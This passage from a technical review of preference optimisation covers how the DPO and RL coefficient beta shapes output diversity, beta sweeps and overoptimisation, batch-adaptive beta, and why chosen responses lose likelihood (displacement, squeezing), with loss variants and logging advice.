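This is the earlier relation between margins, and it holds for any two responses, including pairs that no judge compared. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* uses it to work out when an optimal policy can produce varied outputs. If the rewards are equal, the last term is zero and the two responses keep the reference model's probability ratio at every β. If the reference probabilities are equal, the ratio is exp(reward gap/β). A reward gap of 0.1 makes the better response 1.1 times as likely at β = 1, 2.7 times at 0.1 and 22,000 times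 at 0.01. At 0.001, which the paper describes as a common setting in reinforcement learning, the factor is about 10^43.

When the better response is also the one that the reference produces less often, a single value of β makes the two equally likely:

β = ( r(y₂) − r(y₁) ) / ( log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂) )

Above this value, the response that was more likely under the reference remains more likely, and below it the higher-reward response becomes more likely. GX-Chen and colleagues checked the formula in a small simulation with two good outputs, which had rewards of 0.75 and 1 and log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95 under the reference. The formula predicts a switch at β = 0.132, and the trained policies switched between 0.15 and 0.10. In the three-response example, B becomes more likely than A when β falls below 1.44, and C becomes more likely than A when it falls below 0.56.

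For real text, the optimal policy's ranking switches at much smaller values of β, because reference margins can be in the tens or hundreds. If the better response has a reward lead of 1 and the reference margin is −30, the optimal policy ranks it first only when β is below 0.033. With a margin of −300, β must be below 0.0033. Long chosen responses therefore need a small β even when the judges' preference is moderate.

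The effect of β also depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling both leaves the optimum unchanged. In DPO, the Bradley-Terry model fixes that scale by making the difference in reward between two responses equal to the log-odds that the judge prefers one to the other. In reinforcement learning, the scale depends on the reward model or checker, so a β of 0.001 there isn't directly comparable with the same value in DPO.

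### How a small β amplifies majorities

If a share p of judges prefers y₁ to y₂, the reward gap is log(p/(1 − p)). When the reference gives the two responses equal probability, the optimum's ratio is

π_opt(y₁)/π_opt(y₂) = ( p/(1 − p) )^(1/β)

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove a version for any reference, in which each response's weight is its reference probability times its share of the judges raised to the power 1/β. They put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1 for both RLHF and DPO, so the exponent is between 10 and 100. With equal reference probabilities, the optimum gives the majority's answer these probabilities:

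| Judges who prefer the answer | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52.0% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| 55% | 55% | 59.9% | 88.1% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 69.2% | 98.3% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 94.1% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Only β = 1 reproduces the judges' split. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) reach the same result in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* and stress that the reference must also have no preference between the answers. Suppose the reference gives one answer 99% of the time and the other 1%, while 60% of judges prefer the second. At β = 1, the optimal policy still gives the first answer 98.5% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which a minority view almost disappears, preference collapse. It can occur even when the reward model represents the judges perfectly.

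Xiao and colleagues measured how lopsided real references are by generating two responses to each prompt and comparing their probabilities under Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. In most pairs, one response had nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect this is because the responses differed in length. But these figures overstate the threat to minority views, because thousands of different strings can express one view. If all of them get the same reward, the optimum multiplies the view's total reference probability by exp(reward/β). The comparison between views then still depends on the exponent 1/β, but no longer on the lengths of two particular strings.

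Amplification is sometimes desirable. Slocum and colleagues point out that raters of HH-RLHF disagree in 37% of cases and that much of this may be random error. If 60% of judges recognise the correct answer to a factual question and the rest are careless, a policy that answers correctly 98.3% of the time is more accurate than the judges. But if the judges are choosing the story ending they like better, the same amplification means the policy almost never writes an ending that 40% of them prefer. A dataset usually contains prompts of both kinds, and one β applies to all of them. Slocum and colleagues propose giving the policy's entropy its own coefficient, separate from the one that keeps the policy close to the reference model. Xiao and colleagues instead replace the KL penalty with an entropy term of fixed weight, and keep the policy close to the reference only on responses to which the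 reference assigns low probability.

### What β controls in a DPO run

In explicit RL, β does limit distance. Any policy that scores at least as well on the penalised objective as the reference must satisfy

KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ (average reward of π − average reward of π_ref)/β

With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the limit on KL divergence is 10 nats. DPO has no such limit. The mostly-B and mostly-C policies in the previous section had the same loss, but one was nearly twice as far from the reference as the other.

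In DPO, β sets how far the policy's log-probability margin between the preferred and rejected responses must rise above the reference model's margin before the pair contributes little to the gradient. The pair's weight in the gradient falls below 5% when the difference between the two margins reaches about 3/β, which is 30 nats at β = 0.1 and 300 nats at β = 0.01. How large the difference becomes during training depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and the model. The gradient also has β as a factor, but optimisers such as Adam and RMSProp rescale gradients, so a small β does little to slow training.

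Liu and colleagues swept β for their two 7-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback, using each model as its own reference. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and ranking accuracy on held-out pairs.

| β | Mistral-7B score | Mistral-7B ranking accuracy | Tülu 2 score | Tülu 2 ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 7.57 | 43.5% | 8.50 | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5% | 9.38 | 46.2% |
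| 0.05 | 13.29 | 51.3% | 9.96 | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4% | **10.46** | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | **16.25** | 60.5% | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4% | degenerate | 68.0% |

Both models did best at values well below the usual 0.1, although the differences between the top scores are no larger than the standard error of just over 1 point. Setting the coefficient too low does more harm than setting it too high. Mistral-7B loses 2.2 points when the coefficient rises from 0.01 to 0.1, and 3.9 points when it falls from 0.01 to 0.005. For Tülu 2, halving the best value takes the score below that of the SFT model, and halving it again breaks the model. The larger of two values is therefore safer when the evidence doesn't show which is better.

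Ranking accuracy does not reflect the drop. It rises at every step down the table, and the degenerate Tülu 2 run has the highest value in its series. In a third sweep, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model scored between 4.75 and 5.89 for the same five values of β, compared with 4.82 before DPO. Liu and colleagues see a peak at 0.02, but the differences are too small to locate one. The run at β = 0.001 degenerated.

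Liu and colleagues found a possible reason for the breakdowns in the probabilities of individual tokens. For each token, they averaged the change in log-probability between the reference and the trained Mistral model. Most tokens changed little, but a few changed enormously, and a smaller β increased the number of extreme changes. Among tokens that occurred at least 100 times, the end-of-sequence token, which ends a response, fell the most. It fell further at smaller β, and the outputs grew longer. A fall of 10 in log-probability makes a token about 22,000 times less likely, yet it can be a small part of the total for a response of several hundred tokens. A penalty on whole sequences can therefore look moderate even when the model has nearly lost the ability to stop.

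### How quality rises and falls with distance

Liu and colleagues kept only the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss from each run. Rafailov and colleagues, in their 2024 study of overoptimisation, also scored checkpoints within the epoch and measured how far each had moved from the reference model. Their runs, described above, trained Pythia models on Reddit summaries with DPO, IPO and SLiC, using 92,000 preference pairs per run. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset for 256 prompts.

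Under all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, except for IPO with the largest model, as noted above. DPO and SLiC behaved similarly. The researchers found a similar rise and fall for both with another model, Gemma-2-2B, on HH-RLHF. With only 256 prompts, the standard error of a single win rate is about 3 points, so the evidence comes from the repeated pattern rather than any one comparison.

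At the same β, the smallest model moved much further from the reference than the larger ones did, and its summaries were worse. A β tuned on a 1-billion-parameter model can therefore leave a 7-billion-parameter model at quite a different distance from the reference.

Training time matters as much as β. In the runs with a loose KL constraint, the 6.9-billion-parameter models usually did best within the first quarter of the epoch. After that, their win rates fell while KL kept rising. A quarter of an epoch was about 180 steps, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150. Each run had few checkpoints, so the exact peak is uncertain, but a team that saves only the final model would miss it. Stopping early and raising β both limit how far the model moves from the reference model, so it makes little sense to tune one without recording the other.

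Rafailov and colleagues fitted the curves with a law that earlier researchers had found for RLHF. With d for the square root of the KL divergence and two fitted constants, a and b, it is

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

R is a reward in the original work, but here it is the win rate. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = exp(a/b − 1). If R is the gain over the reference model, it returns to zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL of the peak. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d did about as well, so the data support a hump in the square root of KL rather than this particular formula. Because the constants have to come from finished runs, the formula can help interpolate within a sweep but can't replace one.

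The loss and the accuracy of the implicit reward are easier to measure than the win rate, but they did not locate the peak. Under DPO and SLiC, neither had much relation to the win rate. Under IPO, accuracy had a weak positive relation to the win rate, which disappeared when Rafailov and colleagues compared models of the same size. This casts some doubt on Liu and colleagues' results at small β, since selecting checkpoints by validation loss may have produced poor choices there. Part of the drop at β = 0.005 could be due to training for too long.

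Length explains only part of the decline. Adding a length penalty to DPO changed the curve of the 2.8-billion-parameter model but didn't remove the hump. Rafailov and colleagues also found that the length of a response alone predicted its implicit reward best for the smallest model and, at every size, for runs that stayed close to the reference. They suggest that a policy limited by its size or by the KL penalty relies more on simple features such as length. A large β therefore doesn't protect against length bias, even though a small one tends to lengthen the outputs.

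### Claims of sharp transitions

The sweeps above are coarse, so they could miss abrupt changes between neighbouring values. *The Viscosity of Logic* (Pollanen, 2026) tests 13 values of β from 0.0005 to 0.1 on base versions of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B, and reports what physicists would call a phase transition. Each run lasted 200 steps with four pairs per step and trained small added matrices (LoRA) instead of all the weights. Pollanen then used 14 test items to check whether the model gave a correct answer more probability per token than a wrong one. Pollanen describes a larger β as more "alignment pressure", which is the reverse of its role in the standard loss, where a larger β holds the policy closer to the reference.

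For Mistral-7B, the average logic score was positive only at β = 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012. It was slightly negative at 0.009 and 0.015, and between −0.2 and −0.7 for most other values. Llama-2's logic score stayed negative throughout, and Qwen's scores changed smoothly.

The claim of a sharp boundary is weak. The logic score averages three items, and two of the three were still negative at 0.010. Across five seeds at β = 0.006, the score's variance for Mistral-7B was 0.016, a standard deviation of about 0.13. The positive scores were 0.16, 0.04 and 0.15, so seed noise alone would produce changes of sign between neighbouring values. A broad, noisy peak around 0.01 fits the numbers as well as a transition does. At β = 0.006, Mistral's variance was 27 times Llama-2's on logic and more than 2,000 times on two items that tested whether the model resisted false claims. For a model this noisy, one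 run per β isn't enough to rank neighbouring values.

Pollanen also reports hysteresis, meaning that the outcome depends on earlier values of β as well as the last one. Models trained for 200 steps at β = 0.01 had an average logic score of 0.29. Models trained for 200 steps at 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01 scored −0.12, and the difference was statistically significant over five seeds (p = 0.032). But the second group also trained for twice as long, and the experiment has no 400-step run at 0.01 to separate the effect of the earlier β from that of longer training. Since Rafailov and colleagues saw quality fall with longer training at a constant β, the extra steps are a plausible cause.

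One of Pollanen's warnings has better support: the final preference margin, which DPO training is designed to raise, is a poor basis for choosing β. Across the sweep, Llama-2's logic score fell as the margin rose (a correlation of −0.91), while for Mistral the correlation was weakly positive (0.27). Loss and accuracy were also poor guides to β in the Pythia runs.

### Changing β from batch to batch

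The best β also depends on how much the two responses in each pair differ in quality. *β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) trained Pythia models on two versions of HH-RLHF. One kept the original pairs, whose responses are often similar in quality. In the other, an SFT version of Pythia-2.8B wrote the rejected responses, which widened the gap. On the original pairs, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate from 42% to 33%. On the wide-gap pairs, a higher β improved the model's win rate.

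Wu and colleagues attribute this to how informative the pairs are. They argue that a model can learn fine distinctions from close pairs, which justifies large updates, but is prone to overfitting on easy pairs when β is small. The experiment can't isolate the effect of the gap's size, though, because the source of the rejected responses changed with it. Training on the wide-gap pairs lowers the probability of the kind of text an SFT model writes, which may require a larger β regardless of the gap.

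Their method, β-DPO, adjusts β for each batch:

β_batch = β₀ · [ 1 + c · (M_batch − M₀) ]

M_batch is the batch's average gap in implicit reward between chosen and rejected responses. M₀ is a running average of the same quantity, β₀ is the base value (usually 0.1), and c is a setting between 0 and 1. If c is 0.5 and a batch's gap is 0.4 above the running average, β rises from 0.1 to 0.12. The method also trains on only 80% of each batch and samples pairs with typical gaps more often, which drops many outlying pairs that may be trivial or mislabelled.

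Setting β separately for each pair works badly. Wu and colleagues mixed the two kinds of pairs and compared win rates on HH-RLHF:

| Share of wide-gap pairs | DPO | β set per pair | β set per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50.2% | 49.2% | 57.7% |
| 40% | 29.2% | 16.8% | 34.9% |

They attribute the losses to outliers that receive extreme values of β. Under the formula, a pair whose gap is more than 1/c below the running average gets a negative β, which reverses the preference unless the code sets a minimum β. A batch's average gap rarely falls that far. In the table, cutting the share of wide-gap pairs from 40% to 10% raised ordinary DPO by 21 points, far more than adjusting β did at either mixture.

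On the ordinary dataset, the full method raised the win rate from 26.2% to 30.2% for Pythia 410M and from 51.5% to 57.1% for Pythia 2.8B. Adjusting β without the filter accounted for 1.0 point of the smaller model's gain and 3.7 points of the larger model's. On AlpacaEval 2, β-DPO raised length-controlled scores from 21.0 to 23.6 for Mistral-7B Instruct and from 40.4 to 43.4 for Llama-3-8B Instruct, though Mistral's raw win rate fell from 21.6 to 20.4. These gains are about as large as those Liu and colleagues obtained by tuning a fixed β. A team should try the fixed sweep first, since β-DPO still needs a good β₀ and does not measure KL either.

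### A sweep that records KL

None of these studies tested the following procedure as a whole, but each step addresses a failure that one of them found.

1. Start every run from the same checkpoint with the same learning rate and number of steps. When the starting model is its own reference, try β = 0.1, 0.05, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.005. With a stronger reference, add 0.3, 1 and 3, because the best values in Liu and colleagues' runs were then often around 1.

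2. Save checkpoints early and often, for example after 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the first epoch.

3. At each checkpoint, sample responses to about 500 held-out prompts at temperature 1, without cutting off unlikely tokens. For each response, add up the policy's log-probability minus the reference's over all tokens. The average over responses estimates the reverse KL. Responses from the preference dataset won't do, because the reverse KL is an average over the policy's own samples.

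4. If the estimate is too noisy, compute the full KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at every position and add those up instead. The expected value is the same and the variance is usually much lower.

5. Record the average length, the share of responses that reach the length limit, and the log-probability of the end-of-sequence token where the dataset's responses end. A jump in the first two or a steep fall in the third is a reason to stop the run.

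6. Have a judge compare the samples with the starting model's, and plot the win rate of every checkpoint from every run against the square root of its KL. A win rate near 50% on 500 prompts has a standard error of 2.2 points. Among checkpoints within that distance of the best, take the one with the lowest KL.

7. Repeat the chosen setting and the next smaller β with at least three seeds. If any run at the smaller value breaks down, the chosen value is too close to the edge, and the next larger one is safer.

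8. Sweep again after any change to the model size, the reference, the dataset or the loss. To compare two losses, match them on measured KL, since the same β permits different distances in DPO and IPO.

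## Tracking where probability goes during training

A KL estimate shows how far the policy has moved, but not which responses gained or lost probability. Likelihood displacement is harmful only if the lost probability goes to worse responses, and neither the loss nor the preference margin shows whether it does.

### Why a chosen response can become less likely

Let g_c and g_r be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. A small DPO step on one pair moves the parameters along g_c − g_r. To a first approximation, this changes the log-probabilities in proportion to:

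- ‖g_c‖² − g_c·g_r for the chosen response
- g_c·g_r − ‖g_r‖² for the rejected response
- ‖g_c − g_r‖² for the margin between them

The last quantity is never negative, so the margin grows and the loss falls. The product g_c·g_r measures how much a step that raises one response's probability also raises the other's. It is large for similar responses, because they depend on the same parameters in the same way. If the product exceeds ‖g_c‖², lowering the rejected response reduces the chosen response's probability by more than the direct update raises it. This happens most easily when the chosen response is already very likely, because its own gradient is then small.

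A softmax over three answers shows the effect. A language model turns the prompt into a hidden vector and scores each token by the dot product of this vector with the token's own vector. Softmax then exponentiates the scores and rescales them to sum to one. Suppose one feature stands for agreement, with a value of 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never", and "No" and "Never" match on every other feature. The judge prefers "No" to "Never". The gradient moves the hidden vector along the difference between their token vectors, which is −1 − (−2) = +1, and that is the direction of "Yes". If training changes only the hidden vector, the probabilities develop as follows:

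| Movement along the feature | No | Never | Yes | DPO loss at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.644 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.001 | 0.86 | 0.598 |

The policy learns that "No" is better than "Never" and ends up answering "Yes".

Training a real model also changes the token vectors, which works in the opposite direction. Razin and colleagues prove that if the hidden vector is frozen, training on a single pair of one-token responses can never lower the probability of the chosen one. The outcome depends on which of the two changes is stronger. They also show that the other tokens that gain the most probability are those whose vectors align best with the difference between the chosen and rejected token vectors, as "Yes" does here.

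### From one-token answers to refusals

In their one-token experiments, Razin and colleagues trained each model for 100 steps on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in probability between any two steps, averaged over runs. The last column compares the end of training with the start.

| Model and preference | Largest fall of the chosen token | Change after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B, "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 to 0.27 | +0.18 |
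| OLMo-1B, "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | no clear gain |
| Gemma-2B, "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.77 | +0.71 |
| Gemma-2B, "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | +0.84 |
| Llama-3-8B, "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | no clear gain |
| Llama-3-8B, "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | +0.86 |

In four of the six cases, the chosen token's probability ended higher than it began, so the falls were partly temporary. Even the worst case reversed during training. When OLMo was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the opposite answer, "Yes", had gained 0.40 in probability on average after 5 steps, but after 25 steps lower-case "no", a variant of the right answer, had gained 0.90. Ordinary training may stop before such a reversal because it uses each pair only once or a few times.

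The refusal experiment is more worrying because it resembles real safety training. Razin and colleagues took about 370 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark, and had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each. They labelled refusals as preferred over compliant answers and used a reward model to break ties. One epoch of DPO at β = 0.1, meant to strengthen refusals, lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar falls on test prompts.

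Both models already refused often, so in more than 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. Lowering the probability of the rejected refusal also lowered that of the chosen one, and compliant answers became more likely. Pairs of two compliant answers also did harm. Training only on those pairs, or only on pairs of refusals, reduced refusals about as much as training on the full set. When each pair contained one refusal and one compliant answer, written by various other models, the chosen responses became more likely and refusals did not decline. That run used a fifth of the learning rate, so the contrast within pairs may not fully explain the difference.

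To find harmful pairs in advance, Razin and colleagues derived the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H_c and H_r be the sums of the model's hidden vectors over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses. The score is

CHES = H_c·H_r − ‖H_c‖²

This score has the same form as the condition for a fall in the chosen response's probability, but uses hidden vectors in place of gradients. Computing it takes one forward pass over the dataset. Razin and colleagues tested it on UltraFeedback by training on subsets of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. Chosen responses lost more probability in subsets with higher scores, and gained probability in the lowest-scoring subset. Edit distance, which earlier work had proposed as a warning sign, did not predict the losses.

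The raw score tends to be high when the rejected response is longer than the chosen one, because nearly all hidden vectors have positive dot products with each other. Razin and colleagues therefore replaced the sums with averages over tokens for filtering. Training on the full SORRY-Bench set sharply lowered refusal rates, while training on the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores raised them. But 5% is about 18 pairs, or one update at their batch size of 32, compared with about 12 updates for the full set. Fewer updates alone would be unlikely to raise refusal rates, but they could explain why the sharp drop disappeared. A run on a random 5% would have separated the effect of fewer updates from the effect of selecting pairs by score. The UltraFeedback test is better evidence for the score because its subsets are equal in size.

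### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, start from the push against the rejected response and ask where its probability goes. For a single token, the step works like this:

1. The gradient lowers the rejected token's score and raises every other token's score in proportion to that token's current probability. If p is a token's probability and η the step size, the score changes by η(p − 1) for the rejected token and by ηp for the others.
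2. Softmax exponentiates the scores and rescales them. The most likely of the other tokens received the largest boost, so it always gains. Tokens with smaller boosts may lose, even though their scores went up.
3. If the rejected token was already rare, it has almost no probability to give up. The gain of the most likely token then comes mainly from tokens that had nothing to do with the comparison.

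With η = 1 and four tokens, the result depends heavily on which token training pushes down:

| Token | Before | After pushing down the rarest | After pushing down the most likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Third | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Rarest | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.012 |

In the third column, the rarest token loses less than 0.01, yet the most likely one gains 0.10. In the last column, the lost probability spreads over all the alternatives. Rejected responses sampled from the policy mostly resemble the last column, while off-policy responses, written by other models, resemble the third because they contain many tokens to which the policy assigns low probability. A peaked reference concentrates probability further, because one token then receives nearly all of the boost. Over thousands of pairs, these steps push the policy towards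 whatever was already likely under the reference, good or bad.

Reinforcement learning has the same weakness in a milder form. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the rich-get-richer effect for negative feedback on a policy's own errors. In its formula, the boost to each alternative is proportional to both that alternative's probability and the probability of the penalised token. A policy rarely samples errors it considers unlikely, so it seldom receives the updates that most concentrate probability on a few outputs.

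Ren and Sutherland looked for squeezing in Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. They tracked the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, ChatGPT's paraphrases of both, answers to other prompts and random word sequences. All of these fell during DPO, with the chosen responses falling more slowly than their paraphrases and the rejected ones falling fastest. The lost probability moved to the most likely next tokens. Ren and Sutherland added up the log-probability of the most likely next token at each position in the chosen response, and this sum rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. Longer SFT before DPO made the policy more peaked, and the other responses fell faster.

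That sum measures how peaked the policy is along text from the dataset, not the probability of any response the policy would write. It is therefore good evidence of concentration, but only indirect evidence that the outputs become narrow. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration explains the repeated phrases that long DPO runs can produce.

Razin and colleagues point out a gap in Ren and Sutherland's explanation. The softmax analysis covers only the push against the rejected token. When the hidden vectors are fixed and the prompt is the same, the push in favour of the chosen token cancels enough of the first push that the chosen token's probability can't fall. Ren and Sutherland accept this, but reply that squeezing still dominates when the two pushes act in dissimilar contexts. Two long responses soon diverge, so most of their tokens follow different text. The two accounts are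 therefore compatible. Shared hidden vectors explain why a close competitor becomes less likely, and squeezing explains why nearly everything else does. The accounts can still differ on which response gains probability, as in the earlier softmax example, where "Yes" began far less likely than "No".

Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to run SFT on the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones, so that the rejected responses are no longer unlikely when DPO starts to lower their probability. They tested it with Qwen1.5-1.8B on HH-RLHF, using about 1,000 prompts. The table gives the win rate against the usual pipeline after the same number of DPO epochs.

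| DPO epochs | GPT-3.5 as judge | Claude 3 Haiku as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

The extra SFT made the model slightly worse before DPO and better afterwards. The size of the gain differs between judges, and the second judge's result after two epochs is close enough to 50% that the difference could be due to chance. Adding the rejected responses also doubled the SFT data, so some of the improvement may come from more training. Ren and Sutherland excluded degenerate outputs from the comparison, though they found fewer with their method.

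*Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) later tested the same remedy on Pythia-410M with HH-RLHF, with less favourable results. The log-probability of chosen responses still fell by 12.2, compared with 11.9 under ordinary DPO, although the drop for unrelated responses shrank from 27.6 to 20.3. Squeezing also varied widely between models. On the same dataset, DPO lowered the log-probability of chosen responses by 6.2 for Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 for LLaMA-7B, and on UltraFeedback it rose by 1.1 for LLaMA-7B. This variation is a good reason for a team to measure the effect on its own model before adopting a remedy.

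### When falling likelihoods are harmless

Some falls are a normal result of correct training. *From r to Q*, the 2024 paper on token-level rewards, offers an argument based on forward KL. If SFT on the chosen responses has made them typical samples of the reference, then

average of log( π(y_c)/π_ref(y_c) ) ≈ −KL(π_ref ‖ π)

If the chosen responses are typical of the reference model, they must therefore lose log-probability on average as soon as the policy moves. The formula holds only under that condition, so the version of this argument described in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) goes too far in concluding that the fall is inevitable. The argument also can't be the full explanation, since Razin and colleagues found large falls in some models that had skipped SFT.

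The formula for the optimal policy gives a more general test. A response should gain probability exactly when its reward exceeds β log Z. In the three-response example at β = 0.5, this threshold is 0.63, so B and C should rise and A should fall. If A stands for a whole class of equally bad responses, and a judge compares pairs sampled from that reference model, about 49% of the chosen responses belong to A, mostly because both responses in the pair were bad. A perfectly trained policy should lower the log-probability of the chosen responses by 0.25 on average.

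By the same test, it is a bad sign when excellent chosen responses, such as those written by a much stronger model, become less likely. As β shrinks, the threshold approaches the reward of the best response the reference model can produce, so fewer chosen responses exceed it.

A fall in probability can even be useful if what the model learns from the compared responses makes better responses outside the data more likely, as in the 100-response simulation from *The Importance of Online Data*. This benefit is lost where a small difference in wording decides whether a response is good. In mathematics, only a few answers are correct, so nearly any displacement moves probability to wrong ones. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists four studies in which DPO tended to reduce performance on mathematics and reasoning. Open-ended instructions have more acceptable responses,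 and Razin and colleagues infer from DPO's success on them that displacement is often benign.

### Changing the loss to protect the chosen response

DPO-Positive adds a penalty that acts only when the chosen response falls below its reference probability. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* traces it to the finding that DPO can do badly on pairs with small edit distances. With λ as the strength of the penalty, the loss is

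−log σ( β · [ policy margin − reference margin − λ · max(0, log π_ref(y_c) − log π(y_c)) ] )

While the penalty is active, the gradient on the chosen response is 1 + λ times as strong as in DPO, so the probability of the chosen response keeps falling only if g_c·g_r exceeds (1 + λ)‖g_c‖². In the "No" and "Never" example with λ = 5, the probability of "No" would stop falling at about 0.83. But the hidden vector would also stop moving there, so the margin would stop growing. A real network has other features that it can use to separate the two responses. Where it lacks good ones, the penalty keeps the probability of the chosen response from falling but also keeps the margin from growing.

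A simpler remedy adds the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen response:

DPO loss − λ · log π(y_c)

Razin and colleagues show that, for a single pair, the likelihood term always adds an upward push of λ‖g_c‖² to the chosen response. Its strength relative to the DPO gradient depends on β. At the start of training, a pair's DPO gradient has a coefficient of β/2, which is 0.05 at β = 0.1. With λ = 0.1, the upward push on the chosen response is then three times as strong as the downward push on the rejected one. As the pair's weight shrinks, the DPO gradient fades but the likelihood term doesn't, so long runs increasingly resemble SFT. DPO-Positive's penalty is inside σ, so it fades with the rest of the loss.

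In the refusal experiment, a likelihood term with a tuned λ (0.1 for Llama and 1 for Gemma) prevented the drop in refusals, though filtering by CHES score raised refusals further. The ORPO-trained Mistral models are released examples of the approach. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), the probability of the chosen responses declined little in a run with such a term, but the paper has no run without the term for comparison. As with ORPO, a likelihood term does little to prevent narrow outputs if the chosen responses are all of one kind.

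Mouiche and Bahi's method, Gate-DPO, weakens the push against rejected responses that are already unlikely. Its loss is

−log σ( β · [ log(π(y_c)/π_ref(y_c)) − gate · log(π(y_r)/π_ref(y_r)) ] )

with gate = σ(α(s − τ)), where s is the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities. The training code treats the gate as a constant when it computes gradients. At the default values, α = 50 and τ = 0.10, a rejected response whose tokens have an average log-probability of −1 keeps its full effect. At −3 the gate is about 0.08, and it never drops below 0.007. A second version sets s to the 10th percentile of the token probabilities, with τ = 0.005, so that a few very rare tokens can trigger the gate. This version never reduces the push below 44%.

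The gate also reduces the pair's effective margin once the rejected response's probability has fallen, which keeps the weight on the chosen response high. When the gate is nearly closed, the update does little except raise the probability of the chosen response. On strongly off-policy data, Gate-DPO may therefore behave much like a likelihood term whose weight shrinks as the chosen response becomes more likely.

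The table gives Mouiche and Bahi's results for Pythia-410M on 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, as changes in log-probability from the SFT model. Cal-DPO is a variant that steers implicit rewards towards a fixed target.

| Method | Margin | Chosen responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| IPO | +8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gate-DPO, whole response | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |
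| Gate-DPO, rare tokens | +8.9 | +1.3 | −3.9 |

DPO has the largest margin and lowers the probability of other responses the most. IPO and the first version of Gate-DPO end with the same margin, but unrelated responses lose far less probability under Gate-DPO, so training less doesn't fully explain its advantage. The comparison with DPO is less fair because these runs lasted five or six epochs, and a DPO run stopped at a margin of 8.5 would have lowered other responses' probability less. Cal-DPO comes close to Gate-DPO without a gate. Gate-DPO raised the probability of the chosen responses in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets.

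Evidence that gating improves the outputs is weak. Judges preferred the gated models' responses 52.0% to 68.7% of the time, but on only 30 prompts, which implies a standard error of about 9 points. All 32 comparisons favoured gating, but they share prompts and models, so they are far from independent. There is also reason to doubt loss variants in general. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a 2026 study by Li in which none of 20 variants beat ordinary DPO after correction for multiple comparisons.

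### Which curves to log

A run needs a few hundred held-out pairs and a similar number of training pairs, scored at every checkpoint. The useful curves are:

- The log-probability of the chosen and rejected responses, both in total and per token. If a reward model is available, plot the best-scoring quarter of the chosen responses separately, because these should rise.
- The log-probability of a fixed set of other responses, including samples from the starting model, paraphrases of the chosen responses and answers to unrelated prompts.
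- The average probability of the most likely next token, measured along the chosen responses and along fresh samples from the policy.

A plot of implicit reward can replace the first curve if it is read relative to zero, where a response is as likely as under the reference model. In *ACPO* (2026), when vision-language models were trained with DPO, the chosen reward rose early and then fell to about +2, while the rejected reward fell to −25. *ACPO* describes this as likelihood displacement, but at +2 the chosen responses were still more likely than under the reference model.

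The readings below follow from the mechanisms above, and no study has tested them as rules.

| Pattern | Likely meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen rises, rejected falls, other responses hold steady | The policy is separating the pairs without much side effect | Continue, and choose the checkpoint by win rate |
| Chosen and rejected fall, but the best-scoring chosen responses rise | Many chosen responses were only the better of two poor ones | Continue, and read samples to confirm |
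| Nearly everything falls while the most likely next token gains | Squeezing | Go back to an earlier checkpoint; use pairs sampled from the policy, add rejected responses to SFT or try a gate |
| Chosen falls mainly in pairs with high CHES scores | Displacement by near-identical responses | Read samples for opposite answers, then filter those pairs or add a likelihood term |
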